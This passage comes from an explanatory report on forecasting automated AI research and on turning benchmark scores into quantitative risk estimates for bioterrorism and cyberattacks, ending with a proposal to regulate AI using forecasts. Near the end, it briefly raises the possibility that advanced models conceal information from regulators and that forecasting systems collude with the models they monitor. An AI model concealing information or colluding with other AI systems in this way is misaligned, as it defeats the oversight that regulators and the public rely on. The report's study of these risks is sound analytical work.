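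| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

All of the update's forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, the earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

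To calculate a conditional probability with the last method in the table, the forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions, keep only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, and look at the dates in those runs. Fewer than 200 of 5,000 runs of the most aggressive version would have reached that speed-up. If Anthropic's progress sped up for a reason that the model leaves out, the remaining runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, moved the dates later because it ruled out many of the runs with the steepest growth.

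The other methods provide only limited confirmation because the forecasters drew on much of the same evidence, most importantly METR's report. A large error in METR's estimate would therefore affect several of the dates.

### When one milestone brings the next one nearer

In most of the earlier examples, general capability alone could explain a high conditional probability. But an AI that speeds up AI research also makes later milestones arrive sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

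Suppose milestone A is an automated coder by the end of 2027, and milestone B is AI that outperforms top experts within the following two years. At the ordinary pace of research, AI is equally likely to need another 12 months to outperform top experts (the easy case) or another 36 (the hard case). A has a probability of 0.8 in the easy case and 0.2 in the hard case, and reaching it doubles the speed of research.

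If A happens, B takes 6 or 18 months, so P(B|A) is 1. If A doesn't happen, the easy case has a probability of 0.2, and B arrives in time only in that case, so P(B|not A) is 0.2. The two probabilities differ by 80 percentage points.

Now suppose an outsider decides whether the company gets an automated coder. The easy and hard cases remain equally likely, so B has a probability of 1 with the coder and 0.5 without it. Of the 80 points, 50 are therefore the effect of A, which a benchmark score alone would not have, and the other 30 come from A being a sign that AI progress is easy.

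The size of the effect depends on what else limits research. If engineers spend half of their time on coding and AI makes that half 20 times as fast, they finish their work in 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 0.525 of the old time, a speed-up of only 1.9. Discussing Anthropic's large increase in code, METR researcher Kwa argues that when code takes less work to write, a company can test more ideas, including many it would not have bothered with before, so the amount of code can rise much faster than the number of useful discoveries. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's analysis.

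OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. In September the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected a smaller increase in the overall pace of progress, because research has many other bottlenecks and people still choose which ideas to pursue.

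The feedback can also continue without getting stronger. An automated coder might double the pace of research once, while each new improvement becomes harder to find and computing power grows no faster than before. For progress to keep accelerating, each advance has to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is evidence that the first part of the loop works, but a single doubling can't show whether another will follow.

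### What a 27-hour horizon implies

AI agents can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in companies' own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared agents' horizons, meaning the task length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. These figures imply that OpenAI's agents had a horizon of only about 12 minutes on research tasks in early September.

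The difference is smaller at 50 percent success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that take researchers two to four hours. A horizon of two or three hours is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the larger gap at 80 percent may come from tasks that nobody could complete, which test designers remove but researchers still encounter. Naam also discusses this objection. If 15 percent of delegated tasks are impossible or too vague, an agent needs to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

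Estimates of uplift at different horizons don't give a simple conversion either, because each one measures something else.

| Period | Time horizon of the best public models | Estimate of speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 1 hour | 0.84 for experienced developers (randomised trial) |
| August 2025 to early 2026 | About 2 to 12 hours | 1.04 to 1.2 for developers (probably too low) |
| April 2026 | At least 12 hours | 4 for coding at Anthropic (staff survey) |
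| Autumn 2026 | Up to 27 hours | 1.7 for all of Anthropic's AI progress (METR's estimate and the AI Futures Project's calculation) |

The last estimate is the most impressive, although it is smaller than the one above it. Making every engineer 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by a factor of much less than 1.7, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic's staff also use unreleased models and far more computing power than most customers, so a developer elsewhere with a 27-hour model should not expect the same benefit.

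Someone who knows only that the best public model has a 27-hour horizon can therefore be fairly confident that AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, but not about how much. The table uses the AI Futures Project's uplift formula to show how this uncertainty affects the time from August 2026 until there is an automated coder with an uplift of 20.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Extra speed doubles every 5 months | Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months |
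|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 9 months |

These dates run from spring 2027 to spring 2029. All six calculations use the same target and time horizon, and differ only in how much AI helps engineers today and how fast that help is growing.

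## How is a test result turned into a risk estimate and a decision?

A high benchmark score harms nobody by itself. For harm to follow, someone has to attempt an attack, get useful help from the AI, overcome every other obstacle and cause damage. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations estimate the probability of each step in such a sequence and multiply, and several researchers now do the same for AI:

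expected harm = number of attempts × P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × damage if every step succeeds

A test result matters if it changes at least one of these numbers. The analyst also has to decide how many steps the chain should have. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that short steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But a detailed chain can miss routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Experts may also picture different methods at different steps, so that the product of their estimates describes an attack nobody had in mind.

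### From capable people to epidemics

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti estimates the yearly risk that an individual, or a group of up to five, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti changes some inputs to this estimate if one trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can synthesise influenza, and another finds that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Arrows in the table mark these inputs.

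| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of a release in a year (product) | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

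Together, the three groups have a 0.8 percent chance of releasing a virus in a given year without such AI and 5.6 percent with it. Righetti assumes that 20 percent of releases would grow into an epidemic, so the yearly risk rises from 0.15 to 1.1 percent. (Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every input, give 1.05 percent, and the summary rounds this to 1.0.)

The inputs differ greatly in quality. The numbers of people come from US statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world. Righetti based the figures for laboratory success on an earlier estimate by 12 experts, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and error rates in other skilled work, such as surgery. The figures for practical obstacles draw on records of past plots, in which 26 of 130 attempts to obtain biological agents succeeded.

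Willingness to try is much harder to estimate. Righetti found about two comparable cases among science graduates in 30 years, which suggests roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, but some survey answers were as high as 100 per million. The estimated 20 percent chance that a release becomes an epidemic is based largely on private conversations with experts.

The trial result accounts for only about a third of the rise. If graduates' laboratory success rate goes from 1 to 11 percent and nothing else changes, the yearly risk reaches 0.47 percent. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that the same AI would double the success rate of biology PhDs, raise everyone else's twentyfold, and make people without a biology PhD twice as willing to try. Help with planning adds nothing to the total because Righetti assumes it only offsets the lower average ability of the people AI has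 helped through the laboratory work.

Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five superforecasters, then entered their own numbers. Their median risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Among the experts alone, it rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, and they expected AI to leave 350,000 people capable of making a virus, compared with Righetti's 981,000. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates, so their agreement with those estimates is weaker support than it looks. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input didn't overlap. Their uncertainty also grew with each step of the estimate, with the typical range covering a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for epidemic risk and a thousand for deaths.

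Mid-2025 models had probably not met the laboratory condition. In Active Site's trial, which used easier tasks, the upper end of the 95 percent interval was a gain of 7 percentage points.

### From a hacking test to a probability

Righetti's chain starts with a trial result. An analyst who has only a benchmark score must also judge how much a model with that score would help an attacker. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to make this judgement for one step of an attack. Their paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, reports a pilot study by the research organisation SaferAI. In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked an employee of a large company with a targeted email and now must create and install malware.

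The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25 percent of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts then examined five hacking puzzles from the benchmark Cybench. For each, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to write an answer alone, discuss it in one of two discussion groups, and revise it. The table shows the final answers of the five experts who gave estimates for every puzzle.

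| Fastest human team's time on the puzzle | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues combined the two groups' estimates and put the chance at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that solves all of Cybench. The groups clearly disagreed, which the combined range doesn't show. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks involve many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. More precise scores would not settle this disagreement, because both groups assumed the same score. The researchers therefore recommend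 trials that measure uplift directly, and say that building more puzzles of this kind won't help.

The experts also found the question underspecified, and asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle reliably or only once. Some puzzles take people a long time because they are tedious rather than difficult. Participants also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their answer each time.

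SaferAI later modelled complete attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which covers nine scenarios, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per attack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates as five invented experts.

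The estimated risk with the best AI of the time rose in seven scenarios and fell in two (state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies). The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead or slow these attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the baseline estimates. Narrower ranges that leave out a small chance of very high damage lower the average even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the fall comes from the method.

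Human and simulated experts' probabilities for the same scenario differed by only 6 percent on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had told them it could solve all the easier ones too.

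Phishing showed the largest estimated rise with the AI of the time, but neither benchmark in the models tests the ability to deceive people, so that estimate depends little on benchmark scores. The models also leave out better defences and assume attackers can get around an AI's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help defenders set priorities.

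### How errors build up

If an analyst underestimates each of three quantities in a chain by 70 percent, their product is 97 percent too low, because 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Smaller errors also compound: if four estimates are each double the correct value, their product is 2⁴ = 16 times the correct value, which turns a risk of 0.1 percent into 1.6 percent.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the four estimates is equally likely to be double or half the true value, and the errors are independent, their product is exactly right three times in eight. It is off by a factor of four half the time and by a factor of sixteen one time in eight. But one person's errors are seldom independent, because someone who overestimates what beginners can do at one step will probably overestimate it at every step.

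Ratios are more reliable than differences, because an error in a step that AI doesn't affect cancels out in the ratio. In Righetti's estimate, AI would still raise the risk about sevenfold if only 2 percent of releases became epidemics instead of 20 percent, but the increase would be 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. But decisions about safeguards usually depend on the difference.

Steps that share a cause need special care. Suppose an attack has four steps. One attacker in ten is skilled and has a 90 percent chance at each step, while the others have a 10 percent chance. The average success rate at any single step is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent. Multiplying 0.18 by itself four times gives a 0.1 percent chance of completing the attack. The correct answer is

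0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 6.6%

which is 63 times as high. Most attackers who get through the early steps are skilled, so they are likely to get through the later ones too. An analyst who conditions each step on all the previous ones gets the right answer, 0.18 × 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89.

In SaferAI's cyber models, experts estimated the probability of success at each step given only success at the step before. This is enough if they understand that an attacker who reaches a step has completed every earlier one. An expert who assumes success only at the previous step would answer 50 percent for each of the last three steps, and the product would be 2.3 percent, about a third of the correct figure.

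Righetti made a similar adjustment, reasoning that people who can make a virus are probably competent in other ways. Their chance of overcoming practical obstacles is 50 percent in the report's text, but 26 percent in some of its tables and 33 percent in others. Using 50 percent for everyone except the PhDs would raise the yearly risk with AI from 1.1 percent to 2.0 percent.

Long chains can also understate the danger because people hesitate to give high probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of success, the whole sequence has a 60 percent chance. An analyst who says 80 percent for each step, which may feel cautious, gets 11 percent.

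Leaving out routes also makes an estimate too low. If two independent routes each have an 11 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 21 percent. Righetti's model leaves out larger groups and states, so Righetti suggests treating its result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

### When is a safeguard worth its cost?

A simple rule is to adopt a safeguard if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost, including any benefits that users lose:

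[P(harm without the safeguard) − P(harm with it)] × size of the harm > cost

Righetti estimates that the AI in the scenario would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Valuing each life at $8.75 million, a figure from an American government agency, puts the harm at about $100 billion a year. A safeguard that prevented half of these deaths would be worth adopting if it cost less than $50 billion a year.

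The 12,000 figure is the difference between the medians of two sets of simulations, but the rule is based on averages. A few simulations with extremely high death tolls can raise the average far above the median. If the simulated deaths follow a log-normal distribution with the ranges that Righetti reports, the averages are about four times the medians, and the benefit of a safeguard is correspondingly larger.

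Applying the rule also requires an estimate of how much risk the AI itself adds, not just the rise in a conditional forecast. In the virology survey, the median forecast of epidemic risk rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent a year conditional on a high score, which is an increase of 1,200 expected deaths a year. Suppose a company's safeguards would block 80 percent of the harm its model causes, at a cost of $5 billion a year. The table shows what the safeguards would achieve.

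| Share of the rise that the model causes | Deaths prevented per year | Value | Worth $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 960 | $8.4 billion | Yes |
| 60% | 576 | $5.0 billion | Just |
| A quarter | 240 | $2.1 billion | No |

The rest of the rise still matters for other decisions. The high score may partly reflect rapid progress across biotechnology, which restricting one model won't change. Vaccines and disease surveillance would help whatever the source of an epidemic. A programme that prevents a tenth of all such deaths would save 30 lives a year at the lower risk and 150 at the higher one, so the test result can justify spending on vaccines even if it doesn't justify restricting the model.

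One objection to the rule is that a company pays for the safeguards while the public bears most of the harm, so the company's own calculation will favour doing too little. Another is that the inputs are too uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15 to about 13 percent, and many safeguards would pass the rule at one end of that range and fail it at the other.

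Some regulators set a fixed limit on risk instead. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Such a limit avoids putting a price on lives, but the regulator still needs a credible probability, and there is far less data for estimating one for bioterrorism than for aviation.

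### Ruling danger out

In their safety frameworks, AI developers set capability thresholds and list the safeguards they will add once tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They mostly don't calculate expected harm.

Benchmarks are most useful for estimating risk when models fail them, because a model needs the skill they test to give dangerous help, but that skill alone isn't enough. In the earlier example based on Ho and Berg's argument, the chance that a model is dangerous is 10 percent before the test. It falls to 1 percent if the model fails and rises to 17 percent if it passes.

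Suppose safeguards cost $5 billion and would prevent $60 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above 5/60, or 8.3 percent. If the probability is 10 percent before the test, the developer should already add them, so the result changes the decision only if the model fails, which saves the developer an unnecessary expense. Once every new model passes, the benchmark can no longer change the decision, and the developer needs a harder test or a trial with real users.

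Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model with stricter security and with safeguards to keep it from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to require these measures, though it hadn't established that it was.

In late 2025, developers still typically set capability thresholds and added safeguards when a model reached them, according to SaferAI's cyber report. For some risks, developers have since added evidence that benchmarks can't provide, such as the interviews and internal data METR used in its assessment of Anthropic.

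Murray and colleagues object that developers who don't measure risk can't tell how much their safeguards reduce it, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing each capability separately can also miss risks that come from combinations. A model that is good at planning or laboratory advice, but not both, might pose little danger, while a model good at both could be much more dangerous.

These criticisms are fair, but a developer can check whether a model has reached a threshold without estimating how many people want to start an epidemic. That estimate is one of the weakest inputs in Righetti's chain.

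### Regulating on forecasts

Abaluck raises a different objection to thresholds, that a model may become dangerous before any test reveals it. This is the reason for the proposal, described earlier, to put automated forecasters inside AI companies and let their estimates trigger regulation.

A high forecast would usually lead to a pause in developing more advanced models, followed by a human audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a set period. The forecasting systems would run in secure environments and release only their probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator.

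Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a betting contract. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome to forecast is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029 and in which access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial contributing factor.

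Events such as epidemics are too rare to test the AI systems' accuracy, so Abaluck would test them on more frequent events, such as model release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores and minor security incidents. This would show whether inside information helps, but a system that predicts release dates well may still be poor at predicting epidemics. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. Abaluck would therefore add superforecasters' predictions until the AI systems match their accuracy.

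The companies, or their models, might also hide information. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties, but concedes that regulators probably can't prevent all concealment by advanced models. The forecasting systems might collude with the models they monitor. The regulator would reduce that risk by using systems from several developers and not telling the companies which ones. Systems with similar training could still make the same mistake without colluding.

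Abaluck does not specify what level of risk should trigger a pause, beyond saying that a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would demand immediate action. The decision also depends on how the regulator combines different risks. Abaluck mentions using the largest one as an option. Under that rule, three independent disasters with a 4 percent chance each would not trigger a 5 percent limit, even though the chance of at least one is 11.5 percent.

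A forecast conditional on deployment doesn't show what a pause would change. Abaluck acknowledges this but argues that a high forecast can show that some action is needed, even if it doesn't show which. Requiring that GPT-7 contribute to the incident excludes disasters unrelated to the model, but it also makes the risk without deployment zero by definition, even if attackers would use a rival's model instead. If the forecast is 2 percent with GPT-7 and rival models would bring a 1.9 percent risk of a similar disaster without it, pausing OpenAI alone would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points.
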